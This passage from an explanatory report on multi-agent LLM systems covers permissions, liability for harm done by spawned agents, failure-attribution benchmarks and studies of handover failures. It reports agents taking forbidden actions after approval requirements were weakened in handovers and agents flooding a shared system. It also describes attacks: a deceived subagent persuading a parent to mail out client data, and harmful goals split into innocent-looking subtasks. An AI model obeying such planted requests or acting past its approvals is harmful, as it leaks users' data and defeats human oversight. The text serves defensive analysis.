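A person who approves each step may not notice a dangerous combination either. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe approval screens that show each agent's tools separately but never the whole sequence. They compiled their list of threats with generative AI and had an expert review it, so the list is evidence that the problem is plausible but not that it is common. Tomašev and colleagues similarly warn that someone with a harmful goal can divide it into tasks that each look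 innocent, so an agent that would refuse the whole may accept its part.

### The confused deputy

An agent with few permissions can get around its limits by persuading an agent with more permissions to act for it. Computer scientists call the agent that is persuaded a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. When a user named the billing file in that directory, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler used the permission it had been given for statistics to carry out the user's request.

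At the accountancy firm, the deceived subagent can't mail the folder, but it can report that the bakery's balance is €4,200 and add that the auditor needs the full client list sent to a certain address today. If the parent believes this and sends the list, client data gets out even though every credential was valid and the subset rule held. An agent can therefore do whatever its own permissions allow, plus whatever it can get others to do. If the parent grants every request, the subagent can in effect do everything the parent can, and narrowing its permissions makes no difference.

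LLM agents are more exposed to the confused deputy problem than Hardy's compiler was. The compiler accepted a file name in one place, whereas an agent reads requests, facts and instructions in the same stream of text. A parent agent also has good reason to take its subagent's report seriously, since it created the subagent to find out something it didn't know.

One defence is to judge a request by the permissions of whoever made it. The parent would then refuse to send mail for a subagent that isn't allowed to send mail. But applying this rule to every request would prevent much useful recruitment. The city would gain nothing from the bus company's agent if that agent did only what the city could do for itself.

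A narrower defence is for the stronger agent's operator to list what the agent will do for others. The bus company's agent could give journey times to any registered city but refuse to give any of them drivers' names. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, SAGA, that treats permission to contact an agent separately from permission for each later request, so an agent that is allowed to make contact can still have a request refused.

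### Does narrowing permissions make recruitment safe?

Tomašev and colleagues say that narrowing permissions keeps a compromise at the edge of a network from becoming a systemic breach. A stronger conclusion, that it makes recruitment safe, requires at least five premises:

1. Every harmful action has to pass a check of the agent's credentials.
2. The newcomer's permissions lie within its recruiter's.
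3. The recruiter can tell what the task needs.
4. If no member can do the harm alone, the group can't do it either.
5. No member uses its permissions on behalf of an agent that lacks them.

One objection to premise 1 is that a subagent can do harm without taking any forbidden action, for example by adding up the invoices wrongly. A defender can reply that "safe" here means only that agents do nothing unauthorised, and that testing should deal with errors. But a check on the agent's call can also miss unauthorised actions, because a tool may start forwarding data to an outside company while its name and inputs stay the same. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that catch more than such a check by confining the tool's process or intercepting a browser's requests. Those systems still need an accurate account of which requests count as, say, a purchase.

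Premise 2 is the easiest premise to secure for spawned agents, because software can enforce it with tokens whose permissions a holder can reduce but not expand. The premise fails for agents that bring their own credentials. The defender could limit the argument to spawned agents, but this would exclude the newcomers the recruiter knows least about. The premise also offers little protection if the first agent has far too much authority, since even a small part of that authority may be dangerous.

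One objection to premise 3 is that agents often discover what they need partway through the work. The usual reply is to start them with few permissions and let them ask for more. Zhou and Zhang suggest first approving a limited exploration, then the plan that results from it. But if requests are frequent, people may approve them without reading them, as they may with requests to spawn agents. South and colleagues call this prompt fatigue. Letting one approval cover several related steps would reduce the number of requests, but someone would then have to define what the approval covers.

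The reader and the mailer are a counterexample to premise 4. A defender can reply that the firm should control information as well as actions. In information-flow control, software attaches a label such as "client confidential" to data and copies it to everything derived from that data. The mailer's tool then blocks labelled text from going to outsiders, whichever agent supplied it. Zhou and Zhang describe several such systems, including SafeFlow, which carries labels across messages between agents but relies on a model to assign some of the labels.

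Labels make the premise more plausible, but they also block legitimate work. The bakery's balance comes from a confidential file, so the firm could not mail the bakery its own statement without a rule that permits it. If that rule is too broad, the leak becomes possible again. Agents also have to keep the labels through every summary and handover, and the firm can't verify that an outside agent does so.

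The confused deputy contradicts premise 5. Zhou and Zhang address this by recording what each source of information may be used to decide. Suppose a user permits an agent to send a report to a partner's contact person. The agent may use a trusted directory to identify that person as Alice, because this settles a detail within the grant. If a document contains a request to copy in Bob, he would be a new recipient, and only someone with authority over the grant may approve him. At the accountancy firm, the subagent could supply the balance but could not add an auditor to the list of recipients.

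This works best if software outside the model keeps the list of recipients, because a model that only remembers the distinction can be persuaded to ignore it. Restricting the subagent to short answers is not enough, because if the parent asks whether the partner has approved a letter, a false "yes" could cause the letter to be released without approval.

Without premises 4 and 5, the argument supports the weaker conclusion that agents spawned under the subset rule give the group no authority the first agent lacked, provided a shared record enforces any limits on quantity. But they give an attacker more agents to deceive, and any of them may be able to gain the use of the first agent's permissions through persuasion. The accountancy firm would therefore gain more from removing the parent's mail permission and having a person send the letters than from narrowing the subagent's access further.

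## Who answers for what a recruited agent does

Suppose a company stores business records for small shops, and an employee asks an agent to remove duplicate customer accounts. The agent spawns a subagent to find the duplicates, and that subagent spawns a second one to delete them. The second subagent erases the records of a florist who shares a name with another customer. It had permission to delete accounts, which its task required, so the subset rule would not have prevented the loss.

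The company must now determine which agent erased the records (tracing), why it did so (explanation), and who must answer to the florist for the loss (liability).

### Why settling one leaves the others open

If each agent has its own credential, the database log shows within minutes that the deleter, two levels below the first agent, erased the records. The log doesn't show whether the deleter picked the wrong account, its parent gave it a bad list, or the first agent defined "duplicate" too loosely. It also doesn't establish whether the company owes the florist anything.

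Investigators can sometimes explain a loss before they know which agent caused it. Suppose three agents that delete customer records shared a password and an instruction to treat customers with the same name as one customer. The instruction explains the loss, even if nobody can tell which of the three deleted the records.

Liability can also be easier to establish than the cause. If the company's contract promises compensation for lost records regardless of cause, the company has to pay even if it never finds out which agent deleted them or why. But shutting down only the agent that deleted the records leaves the faulty instruction in place, and a company that stops investigating once it has paid may soon lose another customer's records.

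### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is responsible in cases like this. Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns can't always predict or control its behaviour, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible for all of it. Society would have to give up such machines or accept harms for which traditional ideas of responsibility identify nobody. Applied to the florist's records, the argument runs:

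1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody could foresee or control what the deleter did, because no person chose to create it.
3. So nobody is responsible for the lost records.

One objection to premise 1 is that the law often holds people liable for harm they couldn't prevent. An employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's carelessness even after choosing and training the driver well. A defender of the premise can fairly reply that this liability only determines who pays, and doesn't show that the employer did anything wrong. But that reply limits the argument to blame, and the florist can still get compensation.

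A second objection is that the argument needs premises 1 and 2 to use the same standard of foresight, and they don't. The employee could not have foreseen that an agent would confuse these two florists, but anyone who lets software delete accounts can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones. Premise 1 is plausible if it requires foresight of the general kind of harm, while premise 2 is true only of the particular event. Matthias's defenders can point out that a learning machine may also cause a kind of harm that nobody expected. The argument is stronger in such cases, but most mistakes by recruited agents, such as deleting the wrong file, are of a familiar kind.

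The main objection to premise 2 is that the company chose to allow recruitment. It could have denied the first agent the spawning tool, or required a person to approve deletions. A drunk driver can't fully control the car, but is responsible for choosing to drink and drive. The company may likewise be responsible for an earlier choice that gave up control.

A defender can reply that no single person made that choice. The model's developer trained it to spawn agents readily, the software vendor switched the feature on by default, an administrator granted permission to delete, and the employee wrote a vague request. Each can say their part would have been harmless without the others.

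Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described government decisions to which so many officials contribute that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He objected both to holding only the person at the top responsible and to holding only the group responsible. He argued that officials are responsible for their own contributions, even when others also contributed, if those contributions helped cause the outcome and the officials did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

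By that test, an administrator is partly responsible if they knew the agent could spawn others and still gave it unlimited power to delete. An employee who didn't know this may have an excuse, but then someone at the company should have told them. Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) applied the problem to software and warned against using the computer as a scapegoat.

These objections narrow the gap but do not close it. It is widest when nobody allowed recruitment or had reason to expect it, for instance when an agent without a spawning tool finds another way to start agents. Once such cases are public, operators will find it harder to say they could not have foreseen the next one.

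### What the law on human subagents offers

Agency law applies when one person, the principal, authorizes another, the agent, to act on their behalf. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that the law also covers a third party, the outsider who deals with the agent. In the example, the company would be the principal and the florist the third party.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers how agency law might apply when one AI agent creates another. He quotes section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law. That section defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work the agent had agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Kolt notes that an agent generally can't appoint a subagent without authority to do so.

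An agent can be responsible to its principal for a subagent's acts without being responsible to an outsider injured by them. Under section 2351 of California's Civil Code, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and the original agent is not responsible to third persons for the subagent's acts. If everyone in the example were human, the florist could therefore seek compensation from the company and the deleter, but not from the first agent merely for having appointed others. The company could then seek compensation from the first agent under the Restatement's rule.

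This arrangement only partly carries over to software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) requires both people to assent to an agency relationship, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to be under anyone's control. According to Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025), human agents are always liable for their own torts (wrongs for which the victim can sue), whether or not the principal is liable too. A software agent can't be sued and has no money to pay with, so the florist has one fewer defendant to sue than if a person had deleted the records, and the company can't recover its loss from the first agent.

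Two parts of the law do carry over. An operator can adopt the rule that agents may not recruit without permission, and responsibility can pass up the lineage until it reaches a person or company that is able to pay. But Kolt points out that it is unsettled whether a subagent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal. If the deleter reported its doubts about the two florists only to its parent, the employee might never hear of them.

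The florist could hold the company liable on more than one ground. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes negligent supervision, where the principal failed to train or supervise the agent properly, from vicarious liability, where the principal answers for harm the agent caused within the scope of their relationship. The florist would need at least part of the explanation to prove negligent supervision, because a court has to know what the company should have done differently. Vicarious liability depends more on whether the agent was doing the company's work.

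A court can reach a similar result without treating software as a person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong advice from its website's chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. South and colleagues also conclude that companies may be liable for what their AI agents do.

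Subagency law fits invited agents better, because they often belong to another person or company. If the bus company's agent gives the city false journey times, the city can make a claim against the bus company, even if the error came from one of several agents hidden behind the company's agent card. If a group invites an agent with no identifiable owner, no such claim is possible.

### Recent law, and the duties in the EU AI Act

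California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the simplest courtroom version of the responsibility-gap argument. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability, so premise 1 keeps some of its force in court.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if the victim doesn't prove carelessness. But the directive protects individuals and excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, so it would not cover the florist's lost business records. Neither law has a special rule for chains of agents.

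The EU AI Act focuses more on preventing harm and keeping evidence. It requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. The provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must each generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let these people understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

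These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

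A tool that tidies a customer database probably wouldn't count as high-risk. If the company used the same kind of group to screen job applicants, the duties would apply. The Act would then require logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't expressly require a record of which agent recruited which. Recruiting an agent that can reject applicants would seem to be such an event, though a provider could log less and argue that it had complied. The oversight duty may turn out to be more demanding, because a person who can stop the orchestrator but not its orphaned agents can't really stop the system.

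### How well failures can be explained in practice

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed task. It is closer to explanation than to tracing, because the log already records which agent took each step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When, built from 184 failed runs by 127 groups of LLM agents. An algorithm had assembled most of the groups, each for a particular question. The other runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed group of five agents.

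Zhang and colleagues look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ^(i,t) be the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t. The decisive step is then

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0 }

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. Suppose the duplicate-finder lists the wrong florist at step 4 and the deleter erases the records at step 9. Correcting either step would have saved the records, so the rule selects step 4 and makes the duplicate-finder responsible, even though the deleter did the damage.

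Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. One method showed the model the whole log at once, and another showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake. Showing the whole log worked best for finding the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Showing one step at a time worked best for finding the decisive step, with an average accuracy of 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

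Later work has improved on this considerably. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o, but had it map how information passed between steps before attributing the failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted newer models.

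| Method | Agent, assembled groups | Step, assembled groups | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log (Zhang and colleagues) | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o with a map of the errors (Liao and colleagues) | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

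The GPT-4o results are from tests in which the model did not know the correct answer to the original question. A better method and a better model produced gains of similar size. The last row is less certain than the others because its percentages come from only 63 and 28 runs. Opus 5's 36% on the Magentic-One runs represents ten correct answers.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for the two kinds of group combined, at 72.3% for identifying the responsible agent and 52.7% for identifying the step where the run went wrong. Its system links each step to the earlier ones it used, marks suspicious steps, and follows their effects through the run. In one failed run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, a second agent overlooked one of the films when comparing two rankings, and a later step repeated the resulting wrong count. The system correctly selected the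 comparison as the source of the error. Even so, an investigator who relied on the system would look at the wrong step almost half the time. Its choice is within three steps of the right one 71.7% of the time.

#### Whether there is a single right answer

Part of the remaining error may be in the labels. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had caused a failure. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. The paper concludes that models did badly on earlier benchmarks largely because those benchmarks accept only one answer.

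Results on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, give this some support. It contains 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's designers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, so they knew the cause. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues identified the faulty step 80.3% of the time. The same model, GLM-5.2, scored 69.7% when it was simply shown the whole log, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark. But inserted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, so the higher scores don't prove that ambiguous labels were the main problem.

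Which agent gets blamed also depends on a view of what each agent should have done. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. If the company had used a checker to review the list of duplicates and it missed the error, the checker would be at fault under this rule, while the duplicate-finder would still be at fault under the Who&When rule. Neither rule settles liability, since the company would answer for both agents.

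Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, observe that failures in dividing and coordinating work often don't come from one faulty agent. Existing benchmarks rarely test for such failures. *POIROT* (2026) criticises the Who&When benchmark for its short runs, its small number of generic agents and its lack of failures with several combined causes. Who&When also assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step, whereas subagents often work at the same time.

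#### Why reading the log is not enough

An error is decisive if correcting it would have changed the outcome. In most methods, a model or an expert reads the log and judges what would have happened, without actually making the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the agent and its surroundings to a point before the failure, change only the suspected cause in what the agent sees, and let it continue.

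In the florist's case, the company could restore copies of the database and the deleter to their state just before the deletion. It could then run the deleter several times with the original list and several times with a corrected one, because a model's output varies. If the deleter erased the florist's account equally often with both lists, the bad list would not explain the loss.

A restored environment can appear identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from the saved copies. The copies passed a check for being identical, but when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run. The copies did not include the position of the random number generator, which decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved and restored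 that too, all 24 matched. The test involved no language model, and the final grades were the same either way, so it is unclear how much such differences would affect an explanation of a model's behaviour.

Chen and colleagues found that rerunning part of a failed task raised accuracy for the decisive step from 30.3% to 33.3%, a small gain for the extra work. A company that wants to do this also has to save the state of its agents before anything goes wrong, and a subagent that runs for forty seconds may leave nothing to restore.

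### What a lineage record adds

A lineage record helps most with tracing. In the tree of 364 agents described earlier, an agent in the bottom layer has five recruiters above it. If that agent deletes the wrong account, an investigator can use the record to narrow the search from 364 agents to six, and then to find the person who started the task. Credentials that record delegation can give an outside service the same chain.

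No benchmark result cited here directly measures the value of a lineage record. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* has the closest evidence. It tested how attribution changes when the investigating model loses part of the log. With the full log, the model found the responsible agent 66% of the time and the decisive step 30% of the time. Without the description of the system, which included the list of agents, their prompts and their tools, the scores fell to 57% and 23%. Without the text each agent had received, they fell to 56% and 19%. Chen and colleagues also estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone.

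The text an agent received matters because it can come from outside its lineage of recruiters. For example, the agent that did the deleting might have got its bad list from a file shared by an agent in another branch.

The lineage also leaves out any agents working behind an invited one, so only the bus company could show which of its agents produced a false figure. And the record is no use as evidence if the agents can edit it.

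For liability, a lineage record can show that the agent that deleted the accounts was doing the company's work and that an employee started the task, but not what that employee could reasonably have foreseen. It may also draw attention to the wrong person, because it leads to the employee who typed the request and leaves out the administrator who gave the agents permission to delete accounts. The membership register should therefore include who allowed recruitment and who set the permissions, even though neither recruited anyone.

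## Failures found in tests and in products

There are many studies of how groups of LLM agents fail, but most used agents that were chosen before the task began and stayed the same throughout. Applying their findings to a group that recruits requires asking whether each failure would also have happened in a suitable team fixed in advance.

In the bus-lane task, an orchestrator might start fifty agents to look up one date. That failure comes from changing membership, because a fixed team can't grow. If the orchestrator starts thirty searchers that overload the same archive, recruitment makes the failure worse, because three searchers might have caused only a short delay. If the analyst misreads a column, the failure is unrelated to changing membership.

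The older literature uses the term "agent openness" for agents joining and leaving a group. *PLATO* (2026) distinguishes this from changes in tasks or in an agent's goals or abilities. Some experiments mix these kinds of change, for example by replacing a weak model with a strong one midway.

### Too many agents, or one too few

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes early versions of a search product that started 50 subagents for simple queries. Agents also searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted one another with updates. Needless spawning is expensive because Anthropic's groups of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent.

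Duplicated work had a related cause. When the orchestrator gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A fixed team with equally vague roles could make the same mistake, but its developer could correct the roles once. An orchestrator writes new instructions for each subagent it spawns, so it can repeat the mistake.

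Anthropic responded to needless spawning by adding rules to the orchestrator's prompt. Simple fact-finding gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and only complex research gets more than ten subagents. Each subagent also receives an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and the limits of its task. The rules work only if the model follows them, and Anthropic doesn't report how often needless spawning occurred before and after the change.

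Later models still differ in how well they spawn subagents. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators that created subagents while working on 400 tasks. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI trained to spawn subagents, ran the most at once but saved less time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Weaker orchestrators often repeated work, cost more and produced worse results. The test can't show when an orchestrator should have worked alone, because orchestrators were not allowed to use tools or answer the tasks themselves.

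Another failure, described by Wang and colleagues, is that agents keep passing a task to new subagents until the chain reaches a depth limit or runs out of time. It is unclear how often this happens in products. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents from products in use, including runaway loops and unlimited retries, but these may not have involved recruitment, since a single agent can also get stuck in a loop.

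The opposite failure is that an agent is never added to the group. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse running on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. In AgentVerse, one agent, the recruiter, writes the descriptions of the others. It has to list a set number of agents in a fixed format, and the model sometimes got the format wrong. Format errors of all kinds accounted for 53% of the failures on one general-knowledge test and 57% on a mathematics test. Newer models probably make fewer such errors.

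In *Frontier Autolab* (2026), a simulation of a technology company, the service that approves new agents stopped responding for about thirty minutes during one run, so the group could not start the agents for a board decision, including the one meant to criticise the proposals. A person wrote the decision instead, and the model that judged the run marked it down for the missing criticism. A company that creates its checking agent only when needed should therefore block the decision until that agent has run.

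### Replacing an agent midway

In several experiments from 2026, researchers interrupted an agent and gave its unfinished work to another. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) had an agent running on the model Qwen begin 75 software repairs. They stopped it at up to three points in each repair: after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 handovers. The successor always received the same files, but KC and Budathoki varied what it learned about the work so far. They counted events, meaning the successor's actions and the responses from its tools.

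| What the successor received | Median events (Qwen / Gemma / Devstral) | Repairs solved (Qwen / Gemma / Devstral) |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 / 49 / 175 | 46% / 43% / 34% |
| Files and full log | 41 / 21 / 73 | 52% / 49% / 49% |
| Files and a summary | 53 / 33 / 123 | 51% / 44% / 44% |
| Files and notes under fixed headings | 55 / 39 / 125 | 51% / 44% / 45% |

Successors given only the files had to work out why the first agent had changed the code and which tests it had already run. They needed the most events when the interruption came after a failed test, because the files don't show what failed. Providing the log more than halved the work, and providing the notes gave much of the same reduction with a first prompt about one ninth as long.

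The effect on the number of solved repairs was smaller. For Qwen and Gemma, the gains from notes could be due to chance. The solved rates also overstate what the successors achieved, because the code already passed in 61 of the 181 cases when they took over. In 10 others, the first agent had broken something that worked before. In the remaining 110, where the repair was unfinished, successors with files alone completed 14% to 24%, and the best form of handover raised this to between 24% and 28%.

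A full log can also do harm. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a cheaper, weaker model and a stronger one partway through software repairs, in both directions, and compared the results with each model working alone. The study's 58,000 runs used two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and two versions of GPT-5.6.

| Share of repairs solved | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
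|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 61% | 59% | 55% | 64% |
| Stronger model alone | 79% | 84% | 76% | 86% |
| Takeover with edited files and full log | 69% | 68% | 66% | 81% |
| Takeover with edited files only | 72% | 80% | 61% | 75% |

The scores for each model alone differ between columns because Ganz and colleagues counted only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch.

A stronger model that took over from a weaker one and inherited its full log closed less than half the gap between them. It did better with the edited files alone. A weaker model that took over from a stronger one did better with the log. A plausible explanation is that a model benefits from reading a good log but repeats the mistakes recorded in a poor one.

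This explanation also reconciles the two studies. In KC and Budathoki's main experiment, Qwen began every repair and also solved the most as a successor, so no successor took over from a clearly weaker model. An orchestrator that replaces a struggling subagent with a more capable one may therefore get better results by passing on the files but not the whole log.

Restarting the task with the stronger model is sometimes cheaper still. With the Claude models, a takeover with the full log cost $1.61 per task. A restart would have cost $0.90, including the weaker model's discarded work, and would have solved more tasks. With the GPT models, the takeover cost less than a restart ($0.36 compared with $0.51) but solved fewer tasks.

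Replacing a member can disturb a team even when the newcomer is more capable. In *TeamTR* (2026), researchers trained three small models together as a team. When they replaced the smallest with a model more than five times its size, the team's score on a mathematics competition fell by 18% and then gradually recovered. The team did best when the researchers first trained the newcomer on 500 examples to fit the way the others worked. The replacement happened during training, so the drop is only indirect evidence of what happens when a member is replaced in the middle of a task.

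These experiments all replace one agent with another. None adds an agent to a group already at work or removes one without replacing it, so they are better evidence about handovers than about groups that grow and shrink.

### Decisions that a newcomer misses

A successor can have the right files and still undo a decision or repeat an action. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested this with 739 invented tasks in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*. In one type of task, an agent has already changed the delivery address on an order, and its successor must recognise this and not change it again. Successors received either the last part of the conversation or organised notes of the same length on the facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work.

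GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 45% of tasks when given the end of the conversation, 52% when given notes, and 58% when given the complete history. All six models tested met every requirement more often with notes, although Kimi K2's average score across requirements fell. Li and colleagues kept only tasks that need the earlier history, so the failure rates don't represent ordinary work. But missing information alone can't explain the 42% of tasks that GPT-5.4 failed with the complete history, since the model also has to use the information it receives.

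A handover can include a decision but weaken it through its wording. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks in which a reviewer correctly finds that an action needs approval, and a second step passes the finding to an agent that acts on it. In one example, the handover mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the last agent sends the document.

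When the handover kept the requirement in its original form, no agent took a forbidden action. When the handover left responsibility for the approval to someone else, the requirement was no longer binding in 77% of cases, and the last agent took a forbidden action in 61%. After several rounds of summarising, the requirement was no longer binding in 97% of cases, but agents took forbidden actions in only 32%. An overseer who checks only the final action would therefore miss many handovers in which the requirement had stopped being binding.

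These rates show what can go wrong, not how often it does, because Sun and colleagues chose forms of handover that might weaken a requirement and told the last agent to treat the handover as authoritative and caveats as no obstacle. The roles were also fixed, so no agents joined or left. Recruitment can make the problem worse by adding handovers. Even the lightest summaries weakened a quarter of the requirements. If each handover independently weakened a quarter, three in a row would leave 0.75³, or 42%, of the requirements intact.

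Sun and colleagues repaired 64 damaged handovers by adding a stop label, the missing condition, the person who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. This cut forbidden actions from 85% to zero. Telling the last agent to check for permission instead cut them to 1.6%, but left the handover damaged for any later agent. An orchestrator can therefore shorten the history for a new agent as long as it copies binding decisions word for word.

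### When the group grows

A group can fail because it is large, even if every member was there from the start. Recruitment can make a group large within minutes.

In an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent twelve hours writing an online fantasy game. The agents proposed changes to shared code, and a change took effect only when an agent merged it into the main version. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that agents merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Groups of 80 opened 876 proposals with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6 but closed few of them. Many proposals conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

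Newer models merged most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of merging with substantial work on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the groups produced bad games. The number of merged changes therefore measures coordination, not the quality of the work.

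*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports a similar effect from doubling a fixed group from 10 to 20 agents. Most models completed more tasks in total, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for how efficiently it turned requests into finished work fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's fell from 95.4% to 46.8%. Agents in the larger group had more partners to answer in the same twenty rounds.

In *OpenLife* (2026), an open-ended chat community gradually grew to six agents. As more joined, a larger share of the agents' messages were reactions to one another, and they still rarely started work themselves. There was no comparison group, so the passage of time could explain part of the change.

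Group size is less of a problem when agents don't depend on one another's work. Anthropic also had 45 agents search fifteen software projects for security flaws and share what they learned on a forum. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas where the separate agents had to look. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. A missed flaw did not damage another agent's work, whereas in the game one agent's change could make another's unusable.

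### Why copies repeat one another's errors

Apart from a little random variation in the model's output, two agents behave differently only if they differ in their model, their surrounding software or what is in their context window. An orchestrator that spawns ten agents often gives them the same model and software and very similar instructions. Every copy then draws from the same range of likely answers, so the most likely answer tends to recur.

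In Anthropic's game test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If they had joined one after another instead of all at once, the later ones could have seen that the name was taken, so a parent that spawns its subagents in a batch makes such collisions more likely. In another test, several agents wrote short stories with no guidance on subject and gave them the same title. When a group was free to build anything impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

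A shared habit does the most damage when the agents compete for something limited. Anthropic gave agents job queues to manage on a system with little capacity and no other means of coordinating. The agents started programs that requested a slot thirty times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. One agent with this habit would be a nuisance, but a group can bring the system close to a standstill. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but this would work only if they were willing to cooperate. Software that limits how often each agent can make requests would not require their cooperation.

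The same problem limits the value of recruiting more checkers. Suppose each checker misses an error with probability e, and in a share c of cases all of them see the matter the same way. The chance that n checkers all miss it is

P(all miss) = c × e + (1 − c) × eⁿ

If each checker misses an error 20% of the time (e) and the checkers are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they share a view half the time (c), the chance that all five miss it is 10%, and adding a hundred more checkers will not bring it below that. A checker that runs on a different model or works from different evidence reduces c, so it helps more than another copy.

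Accuracy can keep falling as more agents in a group share the same fault. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) tested a main agent working with role agents, of which one, two or three had the same fault. With a fault that the paper labels "missed", accuracy fell from 96% with one faulty agent to 87% with two and 70% with three when the main agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, and from 88% to 79% and then 47% when it was Gemma 4. When the faulty agents instead gave incomplete help, accuracy with GLM-5.3-Flash stayed between 88% and 90%. Group membership was fixed in these tests, but an orchestrator that reuses one faulty set of instructions for three subagents could create the same situation.

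Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different histories and often different models. Invited agents are more likely to differ in these ways than a batch that one parent has just spawned.

### Failures in groups that never changed

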